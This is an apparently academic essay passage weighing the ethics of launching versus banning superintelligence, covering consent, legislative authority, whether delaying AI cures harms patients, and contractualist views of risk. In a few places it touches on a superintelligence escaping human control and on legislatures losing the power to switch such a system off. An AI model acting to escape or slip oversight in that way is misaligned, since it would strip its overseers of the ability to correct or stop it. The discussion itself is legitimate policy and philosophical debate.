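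Suppose each person may veto the launch of superintelligence and may also veto a ban on it. Among eight billion people, somebody will use each veto, so developers are forbidden to launch and governments are forbidden to stop them. Both rules can hold as long as developers obey theirs, because governments then have no launch to stop. But if a company goes ahead anyway, the government must either stop it by force, which is a ban, or let it launch, and either choice overrides one of the vetoes.

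Taken literally, the consent claim makes the problem worse. If any delay wrongs the patients who haven't agreed to it, they can also veto a company's own pause, and then no course is permissible, including doing nothing. An engineer who wanted to quit would need permission from every sick person. Hardly anyone believes that. At most, patients could plausibly claim a veto over preventing other people from building.

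Deciding by vote instead of giving everyone a veto makes deadlock less likely but still possible. Suppose that building and banning each needed two-thirds support, and that everyone who opposed one favored the other. Neither could pass while support for building lay between one third and two thirds. A simple-majority rule would settle the matter, barring a tie. But Häggström wants a solid majority before anyone builds and doesn't require one for the "fierce regulation" he also wants, so under his rules no one builds if the world is divided.

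### What happens when people can't agree

Such a rule needs a defense, because whatever happens without agreement favors one side. Barnett's presumption of liberty favors the developers, who could go ahead until someone showed a good reason to stop them. He says he can't find a historical case where hindsight clearly vindicated a general principle of caution before momentous events.

Hindsight is a poor way to judge risks to everyone, though, as one of Häggström's examples suggests. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some uncertainty remained about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists who examined the question thought it very unlikely, but in a report dated 1946 they still called further work "highly desirable". The people who went ahead look sensible because the atmosphere didn't ignite, but if it had, nobody would have survived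 to argue that they should have been more cautious.

A presumption against endangering others, like Mowshowitz's, puts the burden on developers instead. Häggström wants them to show convincingly, before they deploy a system, that the risk is small.

Hansson's version starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, though sufficiently good reasons can override that right. He doesn't think it is enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks, because one person might get the benefits and another the risks. But if every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, almost nobody could drive, since most trips don't benefit the strangers they put at risk. He therefore requires that each risk be part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to [the exposed person's] advantage". In the case of driving, people accept the risk from each other's cars,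 and no one has to bear all of it.

Superintelligence fits this rule badly. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and looks for ethically troubling combinations. The head of an AI company is in all three groups. A farmer in Malawi shares the danger, may never receive the cures, and has no part in the decision. A fair exchange of risks also takes time, because people who lose on one occasion have to gain on others, which extinction would make impossible.

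A supporter of the delay argument can apply the same rule to a ban. A dying woman gains little from safety in decades she won't see, and if another country passes the law, she has no vote on it. But Hansson's right concerns risks caused by other people's actions, and other people didn't cause her disease. The right protects her against a ban only if blocking a cure counts as harming her.

Keeping the status quo can't serve as a neutral default here, because "the status quo" can mean two things. If it means a world without superintelligence, keeping it requires someone to stop the developers. If it means the present law, which in most countries lets developers carry on, keeping it may lead to a launch.

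When the risk is serious, the presumption against endangering others is the best of these defaults, because danger to others is the usual reason for limiting liberty. It also allows those still alive to agree to a launch later.

### Who has the right to decide

In an interview that Fortune (2025) reported, Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions, and gave this as one reason for wanting regulation.

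*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) surveys several theories of political authority, and some of them reject the argument that a company may decide for the public because it understands AI better. David Estlund calls this the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing best gives someone the right to rule. Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on equality, and says institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognize. Both arguments apply equally to researchers who want a ban. They may be right about the danger, which entitles them to be heard, but it doesn't give them the right to impose a ban.

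Legislatures have a better claim, because they routinely restrict dangerous activities without unanimous consent, and someone who voted against the speed limit still has to obey it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a page of the online supplement to their book. Governments have already banned chemical weapons, they write, and one more restricted research program would be "a drop in the bucket" for state power. They think superintelligence easily clears the bar for state intervention, though they don't think that bar should be low.

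The same authority could permit building advanced AI. In 1954 the US Congress allowed private companies to run nuclear reactors under licence, without first asking each neighbour. If Congress held an open debate on superintelligence and voted to license it, American critics could still call the decision terrible, but they could no longer say that nobody had authorised the risk on their behalf.

Developers may say they already have permission, since people in a free country may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. They are mostly right about the law, but a legislature that has never voted on a danger hasn't accepted it on anyone's behalf. Secret approval isn't much better. The American government fully backed the Trinity atomic bomb test in 1945, but the public couldn't object because it knew nothing about the test.

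A license would also have to cover the whole program, not just the next model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

A legislature can close a reactor that it has licensed, but it might not be able to switch off a superintelligence. Rost explains that handing power to an expert body normally works because the legislature can monitor the body and take the power back, but argues that this fails when the body understands us far better than we understand it. A vote to build could therefore be the last one with any effect. It is doubtful that today's representatives have the right to give away the powers of every later parliament, and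 a ban doesn't require them to.

No legislature represents everyone affected, either. Americans are about 4% of humanity. If Congress permits a launch, it exposes the other 96% to the risk, and no foreign parliament can exempt its own citizens. An American ban also affects foreigners, because they lose whatever cures American companies would have developed. But their own governments can still allow the work at home, if they have the chips and the researchers.

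Children can't vote either, and they make up almost three in ten people. Parents usually decide for them, but the young and the old have different stakes in a delay. The unborn have nobody to vote on their behalf. People born during a ban can at least vote to lift it when they grow up, if they live in a democracy.

Some people reject the idea that either course needs authorisation. According to an article in Forethought's newsletter about handing decisions over to AI systems, on several plausible views a decision-making system is good if it makes good decisions, whether or not the public has a say. If so, the lack of consent is no objection to racing or to stopping, and the choice depends on the number of lives on each side, which is roughly the comparison Barnett wants. But people disagree about those numbers by factors of ten or more, so someone still has to choose whose estimate to act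 on.

### What each form of stopping would need

A company needs no permission from the public to pause its own work, although on Häggström's view it does need permission to launch. The limits that Altman and Brockman have proposed are harder to classify. If the companies alone decided when to relax a limit, they would be deciding for everyone each time.

Outside auditors with the power to halt a model would need to get that power from a legislature, as a central bank does. The legislature should also be able to overrule them or take the power back. Otherwise a halt would be hard to defend to a patient, even if the auditors' technical judgment was sound.

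The Statement on Superintelligence demands "strong public buy-in" before anyone lifts the prohibition but not before anyone imposes it. A presumption against endangering others could justify this difference. Permission to create the danger would need special support, while a national moratorium, like any ordinary law, would need only the usual support. This justification works only if the danger is grave, so someone who wanted a ban because of a one-in-a-billion risk couldn't use it.

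The House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. Lord Hunt, a member, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead the push for a pause under the Statement's conditions. The Lords is unelected, so a law would also need the approval of the elected House of Commons, and it would bind less than 1% of the world's people.

An international ban can draw on the authority of each government that signs it, but some governments may not sign. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom announcing that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives and would defend themselves. Those six countries contain about a quarter of humanity, far short of the solid majority that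 Häggström wants before a launch, and not all of their citizens can vote their leaders out.

The coalition's case would rest on self-defense, which doesn't need the consent of the person restrained. For example, a man may knock a lit match out of a stranger's hand in a room full of gas. But self-defense depends much more than legislation does on the danger being real, because a parliament can have the right to pass a law even if the law is mistaken. If the danger turned out to be tiny, the coalition would have coerced a country that never agreed to the ban, and patients there would have needlessly lost their chance of a cure.

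A ban that lasted decades would also outlast many of the people who approved it. After 18 years, every child alive at the start would be an adult living under a rule they had never voted on. The sunset clauses that Carlsmith suggests would give those adults a say, and would let the sick argue for ending the ban while they were still alive.

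## Whether blocking a benefit harms the people who would have had it

A legislature can have the right to ban superintelligence and still harm people by doing so, just as it can harm a farmer by lawfully building a highway through his land. The harm claim is that a ban on AI harms the patients AI would have cured. Whether this counts as harm matters because most people think a government needs a stronger reason to harm someone than to leave her without help.

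### The surgeon and the scientist

In the online discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, Barnett wrote that a pause would do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. A critic objected to the word "harm". The critic said that people sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered a cure, or an agency that refused her a grant.

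Barnett replied that if a man held a gun to a surgeon's head and stopped her from saving your life, he would harm you. He thinks a government does the same when it forcibly prevents companies from speeding up medicine with AI. He considers this very different from merely choosing not to work on medicine, which is declining to contribute.

The critic agreed about the gunman but didn't think the force made the difference. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms her patient without forcing anyone to do anything. And forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people who might have used her discoveries, because they have no right to work she hasn't done unless the public has already paid for it. If one of those people dies of cancer, most people will say the cancer killed him, even if she might have found a cure.

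Barnett admitted that he could never sue the policymakers, though he didn't see why that mattered. The critic admitted that anyone who dies suffers a harm, but still denied that people who slow down research are responsible for it. The critic was mainly worried that calling a policy harmful puts an extra burden on supporters of regulation, because a policy that causes harm needs a stronger justification than one that fails to prevent it.

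Barnett's reply is hard to reconcile with his doubts about the distinction between acts and omissions. He needs some such distinction to explain why the gunman is worse than a student who decides not to become a surgeon. Otherwise, the claim that blocking a benefit harms people adds nothing to his argument beyond the number of deaths. But if he accepts such a distinction, he must also apply it to developers, who would be creating a new danger.

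### What would have happened otherwise

The counterfactual comparative account of harm, a leading philosophical view, supports Barnett. *Doing Harm*, a 2023 reply to the philosopher Justin Klocksiem, defines it as the view that an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off had it not happened.

Suppose a woman dies of leukemia at 40 during a ban. If AI would otherwise have cured her and she would have lived to 80, the ban deprived her of 40 years and therefore harmed her, even though leukemia killed her and the legislators meant well. But if the AI would have killed everyone when she was 38, the ban gave her two extra years. So even on the account most favorable to Barnett, nobody can say whether a ban harms her without knowing how dangerous the AI would have been.

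The counterfactual account also seems to count too many things as harm. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom *Harm* quotes, imagines that Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker convinces Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, because Batman only failed to give him a present.

Regulators of AI resemble the Joker more than Batman, because they come between a giver and the people who would have received something. The Joker uses only persuasion. If he had taken the clubs at gunpoint, he would have robbed Batman, but it would be odd to say that he had robbed Robin. The critic said much the same about the scientist who has to retire. Yet the surgeon's patient seems to be a victim of the gunman. Both cases now involve force, so force can't explain the difference. But a life matters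 far more than golf clubs, and the patient is already on the operating table.

*Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (Klocksiem 2022) defends the account against Bradley's objection, but *Doing Harm* finds three sets of problems with the defense. Another possible reply is that Batman does harm Robin, but only slightly and well within his rights. This reply preserves the account but makes the harm claim less significant. If harm is that common, everyone who invests in a casino instead of a cancer drug also harms patients, and showing that a ban harms people would no longer place much of a burden on its supporters.

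The counterfactual account has the opposite problem when someone else would have caused the same harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an assassin, Sassan, who shoots Victor while a second assassin waits to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died anyway, so the account implies that Sassan hasn't harmed him, which is absurd.

AI developers often say that if they don't build superintelligence, a competitor will. On the counterfactual account, this would be a strong defense. If a company's system killed everyone a month before a rival would have launched an equally deadly one, the company would have harmed people only by depriving them of one month of life. Anyone who uses this account to argue that regulators harm people by blocking AI has to accept the same reasoning when developers use it.

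In *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme traces such failures to judging every act by the same criterion, and would instead give priority to the alternatives relevant to the question at hand. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle the argument about AI, because the two sides disagree about which alternative is relevant. Barnett compares a ban with AI that goes well, while Yudkowsky compares a ban with AI that kills everyone.

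### Worse off than before, or than she was owed

Some philosophers measure harm from a historical baseline, as *What it means for an event to harm* does. On the simplest version, an event harms someone only if it makes her worse off than she was before. Robin had no clubs before and has none afterward, so he is unharmed. By the same reasoning, a ban that postpones an economic boom doesn't harm people who stay as rich as they are. This weakens the half of the delay argument about lost prosperity.

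A woman with leukemia who was alive when a ban on advanced AI began and died before it ended did become worse off, but it is unclear whether the ban or the leukemia made her so. Philosophers such as Seana Shiffrin, who think harm doesn't require making someone worse off, can say that death is a harm in itself, but they still have to decide who or what caused it.

Harm can also be measured against what a person is owed. An employer who withholds wages harms his workers even if they are no poorer than last month, while one who withholds a bonus he never promised does not. The critic's remark about the scientist's future work fits this approach. If patients have no claim to an undiscovered cure, a ban takes nothing that is theirs. They might still have a claim, under morality or human rights law, that nobody should obstruct those who want to discover it. But Barnett couldn't then rely on the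 word "harm" without first establishing that claim.

Bradley concluded that moral philosophers should avoid the notion of harm altogether. In this case they could do without it fairly easily, because Barnett and his critic agree that the patient dies and that her death is terrible for her. They disagree about how a ban is connected to her death.

### Coming between a patient and her rescue

That disagreement is about the difference between doing harm and allowing it. In *Killing and Letting Die*, the philosopher Philippa Foot traces a death back along the sequence of events that led to it. Someone is the agent of the death if they start that sequence, for example by poisoning a drink, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. Someone who could have interrupted the sequence but did not has allowed the death.

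Foot connects this with two kinds of rights. People have rights against interference, and they sometimes have rights to goods or services. Interfering with someone usually requires more justification than withholding help. Hardly anyone believes that buying a winter coat with money you were about to give to charity is as bad as murdering someone to get the money for it.

James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. He compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with one who finds the boy already drowning and watches. The second man seems just as bad. Foot answered that we owe children special care, so each man violates a strict duty, though not the same one. This doesn't show that the two duties are equally strict in every situation. Her answer is a good one, but it also means that allowing a death can be as wicked as causing it, so an official who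 blocked a cancer drug out of spite could not excuse himself by saying that the cancer killed the patients.

Regulators don't cause disease, so they seem at first only to allow the deaths that result from it, but a regulator who sends inspectors into a laboratory is taking action. Foot uses the term "enabling" for removing an obstacle that would have stopped a fatal sequence, and she counts it as a way of allowing harm.

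That classification looks wrong in some cases. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan discusses cases in which someone removes what is keeping another person alive. In one, a man jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net beneath him. If the man's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, she lets the man die. McMahan explains that the firefighter is withdrawing her own aid. On his account, removing protection counts as letting someone die only if you provided it, and only if it either needs your continued effort or hasn't begun to work yet.

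The enemy's malice may be influencing our judgment here, so Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, gives a case without it. A private citizen needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. Woollard thinks the citizen may take his own net from under the falling man, because he is only refusing to let the man use it, but may not take a net that belongs to the man, even though his motive would be the same.

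Hanser (1999), in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, adds a separate category for people who block a rescue. He says they do harm, but that this is morally no worse than letting someone die, other things being equal. Barnett could readily accept that blocking a rescue does harm, but that claim loses most of its value to him if the harm is no worse than letting someone die. Other things are not equal, however, when the victim needs something that doesn't belong to the person who blocks it. A ban would idle chips and models that belong to companies, not to the government, so Hanser's view still gives Barnett a good deal of support.

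Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also treat removing a barrier as its own category. They think people should give up more to avoid it than to avoid allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm directly. In studies by Barry and colleagues, ordinary people made a similar distinction.

### Declining to look for a cure

A biochemist who might have cured leukemia becomes a wine merchant instead. On the counterfactual account, she harms thousands of people, but only people who accept that account would say so. She owes strangers some help, but surely not her whole career.

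A company that pauses its own AI research is in much the same position as someone who cancels a donation. Woollard told Marshall, in *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, that someone who cancels a direct debit to a charity does something, but merely allows harm, because she only keeps her own money from helping. McMahan imagines a man whose accountant has misunderstood him and is about to give 10% of his income to save the lives of people in a remote village. If the man phones to stop the payment, he may be selfish, but he hasn't killed the villagers.

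It also doesn't matter much that patients were expecting the company's help. Warren Quinn describes a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbor's furnace, but one day rushes off to save some friends without doing it. If the neighbor freezes, the man has let him die rather than killed him. Most people would also forgive the man because he had other lives to save, and a company that pauses for safety would give the same reason.

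A company has less freedom to stop once people depend on it. Woollard says many people would call it murder if a man pulled his own net from under someone in midair because the heat might damage its expensive frame. They would not say this of a man who never put his net there. A company that shut down an AI system that was controlling a patient's ventilator would resemble the man who pulls away his net, as would a surgeon who walked out mid-operation. But Anthropic's six-week delay and Irving's conditional pause apply to training new models, so they leave existing systems running.

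### Intercepting a finished cure

Suppose a van is carrying a proven leukemia drug to a hospital that has paid for it, and a man slashes the tires. The patients die before another van can reach them. Foot might say that he only enabled their deaths, but on McMahan's account he killed them, because he removed protection that someone else had provided. Either way, he did something far worse than the biochemist did by going into the wine trade.

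Courts sometimes take this view too, despite what Barnett's critic said about lawsuits. In August 1977, someone threatened Darrell Soldano in a California saloon. Another customer crossed the street to the Circle Inn and asked the bartender to call the police or let him use the phone. According to a lawsuit by Soldano's child, the bartender refused both requests, and a gunman shot Soldano dead. In *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), the California Court of Appeal held that the bartender had a duty to call the police or let the customer call, and allowed the case to go to trial.

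The judges relied on an established legal rule against negligently stopping someone who "is giving or is ready to give" help that another person needs to avoid physical harm. They did not say that the bartender had to go to Soldano's aid, so a person with no duty to rescue can still have a duty not to obstruct a rescuer. This supports Barnett, though not his emphasis on force, since the bartender only refused to let someone use his employer's phone.

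But the rule is narrow. Soldano was in immediate danger, and letting someone use the phone would not have burdened the bar or put anyone at risk. In *Stangle v. Fireman's Fund Insurance*, a later case which Lexplug summarizes, a California court refused to extend the duty to a man who wanted to report a theft, because nobody was in imminent physical danger.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, also rejected an attempt to apply the idea to medicine in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). The Alliance wanted terminally ill patients to have access to drugs that regulators had not yet approved, and compared the regulators to people who interfere with a rescue. According to Lexplug, the court held that the doctrine gives nobody a right to take the "enormous and unknown risks" of unproven treatments. Those patients mainly wanted to risk their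 own lives, whereas an AI developer who claimed the same protection would also be risking everyone else's.

No leading proposal to halt AI would stop a finished cure from reaching patients. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, people could keep using existing models, and doctors could still test any drug those models had already designed. Barnett's surgeon is ready to operate on a particular patient, knows how to save her, and would endanger nobody else by operating. Barnett's comparison therefore fits the man with the van much better than it fits a ban on research.

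### Forbidding research that might yield a cure

Savulescu (2010), in *Our Lethal Moral Ideals*, discusses a case closer to a ban on research. Henry was a boy with Fanconi anemia, an inherited disease, and needed a bone marrow transplant. His parents tried to have another child who could be his donor, using a technique that tests embryos before implantation. Congress then shut down the laboratory working on the technique, calling the work illegal stem cell research. Savulescu quotes a New York Times article that said the 18-month delay "may well have cost Henry his life".

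Henry's mother went through nine cycles of treatment before and after the shutdown, each with embryos that matched him, and none led to a birth. Any attempts she missed during those 18 months might have failed too. But the laboratory was already working to save Henry in particular and could produce suitable embryos, so the effort to save him was much further along than anything AI companies can offer most patients.

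Nobody yet knows which future model would cure leukemia, or whether any would do so in time for a woman who is ill now. Hanser counts someone as prevented from being saved only if her rescue was actually on its way. If a ban succeeds, nobody will ever find out whether the woman meets that condition, because the research that would have settled it will never take place.

This uncertainty doesn't excuse the government entirely. Suppose 1,000 patients will die without a cure, and a research program has a 5% chance of finding one in time. If the government forbids the program, 50 more patients will die on average. Each patient loses a 5% chance of survival, and many of them would pay a great deal for that chance. Supporters of a ban can hardly dismiss this loss as speculation, since they also object to a chance of death when they accuse developers of endangering everyone.

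Ownership complicates the patients' complaint. Timothy Hall thinks the wrongness of denying people a resource depends largely on who has a right to it. Patients don't own the laboratories, so the developers have the more straightforward complaint against a ban. But the government doesn't own them either. A government that cuts its own research budget, like the agency that refuses a grant in the critic's example, is withholding its own resources, whereas one that sends police to close a private laboratory is taking away someone else's.

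A national moratorium like the one Sanders and Casar proposed is an example of blocking a benefit. It would carry prison terms, so its sponsors couldn't claim to be merely letting nature take its course. Woollard notes that philosophers who study the removal of protective barriers have also considered less direct ways of blocking a rescue, such as stopping anyone from creating the barrier in the first place. If AI research endangered nobody and a government banned it to please a rival industry, the patients who died waiting for treatments would have good reason to feel wronged, not merely unlucky.

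A ban in one country leaves researchers in other countries free to continue. If a Japanese laboratory found a cure in the same year an American one would have, and sold it everywhere, the American ban would have left patients no worse off. A global ban would close the Japanese laboratory too.

### Stopping a rescuer who endangers someone else

None of the rescuers so far has put anyone else in danger. Foot compares two rescues, one of which would. In the first, you are driving a jeep to save five people from the rising tide when you hear that one person elsewhere also needs help. You may leave him and save the five. In the second, one man is trapped on the narrow road ahead, and you can reach the five in time only by driving over him. Foot thinks you must stop, even though the five will drown. In both cases, saving the five would leave one person dead, but in the second you would have killed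 him.

Now suppose you are willing to drive on, and a bystander blocks the road with her truck. The five drown because of what she did. They would have been better off if she had stayed at home, so on the counterfactual account she has harmed them. But you had no right to drive over the man, and the five had no right to a rescue that required it. She therefore owes nobody an apology, though she may grieve for the five.

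Another of Foot's examples is closer to AI. A factory could make a substance that would save many lives, but making it would expose one person to deadly fumes. Foot says the owners may not knowingly go ahead, even though the poisoning is only a side effect. She says we also may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people than the flood, but we may divert an existing flood toward a place where fewer people would drown. A superintelligence that escaped human control would be like a new flood rather than a diverted one, because disease has never threatened to kill everyone at once.

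Patients may object that this treats their lives as a bonus. Losing your life feels different from missing a benefit, and describing a choice differently can change what people choose. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When they said that a treatment would save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble that would probably save nobody but might save everyone. When they said instead that 400 people would die under the same treatment, only 22% preferred it.

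Frances Kamm has an example that avoids this problem. You are driving five healthy people to a hospital for an antidote before poisonous snakes overrun the town, and a sixth healthy person is blocking the road. Everyone stands to lose a life they now have, but it still seems wrong to run the sixth person over. So the patients can be right that they face a loss and still have no claim to a rescue that kills someone else.

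The man on the road in Foot's example faces certain death, but superintelligence might harm nobody. An ambulance that runs a red light puts pedestrians at a small risk, and most of us would be furious with anyone who blocked it. How strong Foot's objection is therefore depends on how great the danger is, and she gives no figure for how much is too much.

Her example does suggest a rough one. If saving five people can't justify killing one, and we count a risk of death in proportion to its size, a dangerous rescue must save more than five lives for each life it is expected to take. By Barnett's figures, a year's delay causes as many expected deaths as a 0.8-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. Dividing that by five, someone who accepted Foot's verdict would refuse to launch a year earlier if doing so raised the risk by more than about 0.16 points. Philosophers disagree about whether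 risks and certain deaths can be compared this way, but even this simple version makes the acceptable risk at most a fifth of what Barnett's count of lives would allow.

If superintelligence is as dangerous as feared, banning it is like using a truck to block a jeep that would run over a trapped man. A global ban would work better than a national one, because a company in another country could otherwise still build it. But the danger doesn't justify blocking harmless work, just as saving the trapped man doesn't justify closing roads where nobody is trapped. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would limit training by the amount of computing power used, whatever the model was for, so it could stop harmless medical research along with dangerous research. They need a separate reason for that part of the ban, such as evidence that inspectors couldn't tell the two apart. If inspectors could,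 the treaty should exempt the harmless work.

### When the people in danger are also the people waiting for rescue

In Foot's example, the man trapped on the road gains nothing if you drive over him to save five others from the tide. With superintelligence, most people are in both positions, because building it could kill them or save them. Bostrom's heart patient is too, since he might die on the operating table but gains the extra years if the surgery works.

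Foot's objection is much weaker when the person in danger wants the rescuer to go ahead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of Quinn, a right against harm makes it wrong to harm someone unless she wishes it, which is why a surgeon may cut a willing patient. If everyone alive wanted to take the risk, it would be hard to describe the launch as an attack on any of them. But people may differ on whether they want to take it, even within one family.

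Suppose the woman with leukemia has a 10% chance of surviving the next five years. A launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, but if it goes well, it has a 50% chance of leading to a cure in time for her. The launch would raise her chance of surviving from 10% to 44%. Over the same five years, it would lower her healthy ten-year-old son's chance from about 99.9% to just under 80%. He may need AI's cures one day, but he has time to wait for a safer launch.

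Someone who simply adds up chances, as Barnett's view of ethics suggests, would favor the launch if the mother and son were the only two people in the world, because she gains 34 percentage points and he loses 20. But far more people are like the son, since only about 4% of people die in any five years at today's death rate.

Quinn would object even if the numbers favored the mother. He argued that a person's body is his own only if his say over it can outweigh the greater needs of others. On that view, her illness doesn't entitle a developer to risk her son's life, and a government that stops the developer isn't denying her anything she had a right to demand. She does have a claim to help that endangers nobody else, so a government that blocks the fastest route to a cure has a strong reason to spend more on the slower ones.

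## Whether people would accept the risk or the delay if asked

A developer could ask the woman with leukemia and her son what they want, but nobody has asked most of humanity. Writers on both sides therefore guess at the answer. Philosophers use the term "hypothetical consent" for the agreement people would give under suitable conditions.

Decker expects people to risk death for immortality and points out that they already take risks every day for lesser pleasures. Häggström imagines asking an average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 would be worth taking in order to live to 1,000. He thinks the person would most likely dismiss the question rudely rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A supporter of launching advanced AI could say that such people misunderstand what they want. Häggström calls that paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes the kind that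 offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

Häggström cites no survey either. Both men could be right, because someone might accept a one-in-a-million chance of death in exchange for immortality but refuse a one-in-a-hundred chance.

### A justification for each person

The best argument for relying on hypothetical agreement comes from contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Contractualists think an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, and nobody may add the objections together. So if you can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare a million other people a mild headache, contractualists think you must save Ann, because no single headache is as bad as her death.

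It is less clear what contractualists should say about risks. Frick (2015) argues in *Contractualism and social risk* that we should judge a risky policy ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will gain and who will lose. Rüger (2018) explains the idea in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralyzed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children would die.

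Suppose Ann were the only child, and a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralyzed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine then gives her 8 and the second an average of 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same reasoning holds for every other child, so Frick would choose the second vaccine for all of them. He could tell even the children who die that he made the best choice for each of them given what he knew at the time.

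A developer could try to argue that everyone on Earth would accept the risk if asked. On Bostrom's basic figures, launching advanced AI greatly lengthens the average person's expected life, even with a 20% chance of killing everyone. If everyone were average, launching would therefore be better for each of them than never launching. A regulator could make the same argument for a delay. If the risk were higher and falling steadily, waiting some years would lengthen everyone's expected life more than launching immediately.

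### When someone has to lose

Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on whether we know who the victims will be. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he will shoot. One box has ordinary glass, so a shot would kill the person inside. The other 25 have thick glass, so shots would disfigure the people inside, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist will tell you to spare her, because her death would be much worse than any one disfigurement.

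If the boxes are instead opaque, any hostage might be in the ordinary one. Each hostage can then expect about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, he may therefore kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should matter morally, and it is hard to disagree.

We already know some of the people who would lose from a delay in AI, because they are in hospital. On Frick's view, when people's interests conflict, we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, however many people have weaker ones. In the earlier example, a launch raised the mother's chance of surviving five years by 34 percentage points and lowered her son's by 20. If both had equally long lives to gain, her claim against waiting would be stronger than his against launching, and on Frick's view launching would be right even if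 eight billion people were in his position.

Hardly anyone would accept a one-in-five chance of killing everybody for the sake of one patient. A contractualist could reply that complaints about being killed count for more than complaints about not being saved. This reply is sensible, but it relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, so it would not persuade people who reject that distinction.

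*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes discounting people's complaints by the objective risk, not by the risk estimated from what anyone knows. When a developer says that a finished system has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the figure may mostly reflect the developer's ignorance, since the system may already be certain to kill everyone or certain not to. If it is certain to, everyone has a complaint against certain death, and the developer can't reduce that complaint by citing the 20% estimate. This doesn't help much in deciding whether to launch, because the developer doesn't know which kind of system it has.

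*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the victims of a risky practice deserve reasonable compensation. A government that delayed AI could at least compensate patients, for example by paying for their care or other research into their diseases. After an extinction, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation.

Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, thinks that judging policies only by their outcomes has counterintuitive results, as does judging them only by people's prospects beforehand. Suikkanen would count both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with, so people who survived a reckless AI launch could still complain about the danger they had been in.

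### The patient is awake

Even a perfect argument that people would agree is different from their agreement. The surgeon in Bostrom's comparison may be sure that her patient would say yes if he thought about it calmly, but she still needs his consent.

On the contractualist view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who follows principles you couldn't reasonably reject is acting on principles you can be said to have authorized yourself. But patients could reasonably reject a rule that let surgeons operate on them against their will whenever the odds were good, even if each operation improved the patient's prospects. So the principle everyone would accept requires the surgeon to ask. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more bluntly that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

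Doctors presume consent when a patient is unconscious and will die if they wait. AI developers can't presume humanity's consent to a launch in this way, because by Bostrom's own calculations the best pause beforehand often lasts months or years, which is long enough to ask people. A regulator can't presume consent to a delay either, just as a doctor can't justify refusing a patient who wants an operation by saying that he would wait if he were calmer. That patient, however, would be risking only his own life, whereas launching advanced AI would also risk other people's.

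Guesses about what patients want are also often wrong. Bostrom cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would have made decisions for them expected them to give up more. When the researchers asked the survivors again a year later, the survivors would give up even less. If someone who knows a patient well can misjudge this, a developer's guess about what eight billion strangers want deserves very little weight.

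### Five years left or sixty

People's interests also differ too much for one guess to fit everyone. Bostrom's rule for choosing between launching now and never launching can be applied to one person at a time:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (years left without a launch ÷ years left after a successful one)

The table compares an old man who has five years left with a girl who has sixty.

| What a successful launch would give them | Highest acceptable risk for the man | Highest acceptable risk for the girl |
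|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years to live | 99.6% | 95.7% |
| 20 extra years | 80% | 25% |
| 20 extra years, and life twice as good | 90% | 63% |
| 5 extra years | 50% | 8% |

If superintelligence abolishes aging, the man and the girl hardly disagree, and both should prefer an extremely dangerous launch to none. If it adds only 20 years to each life, they disagree sharply. At a 40% risk of death, launching raises the man's expected remaining life from five years to 15 but lowers the girl's from 60 to 48.

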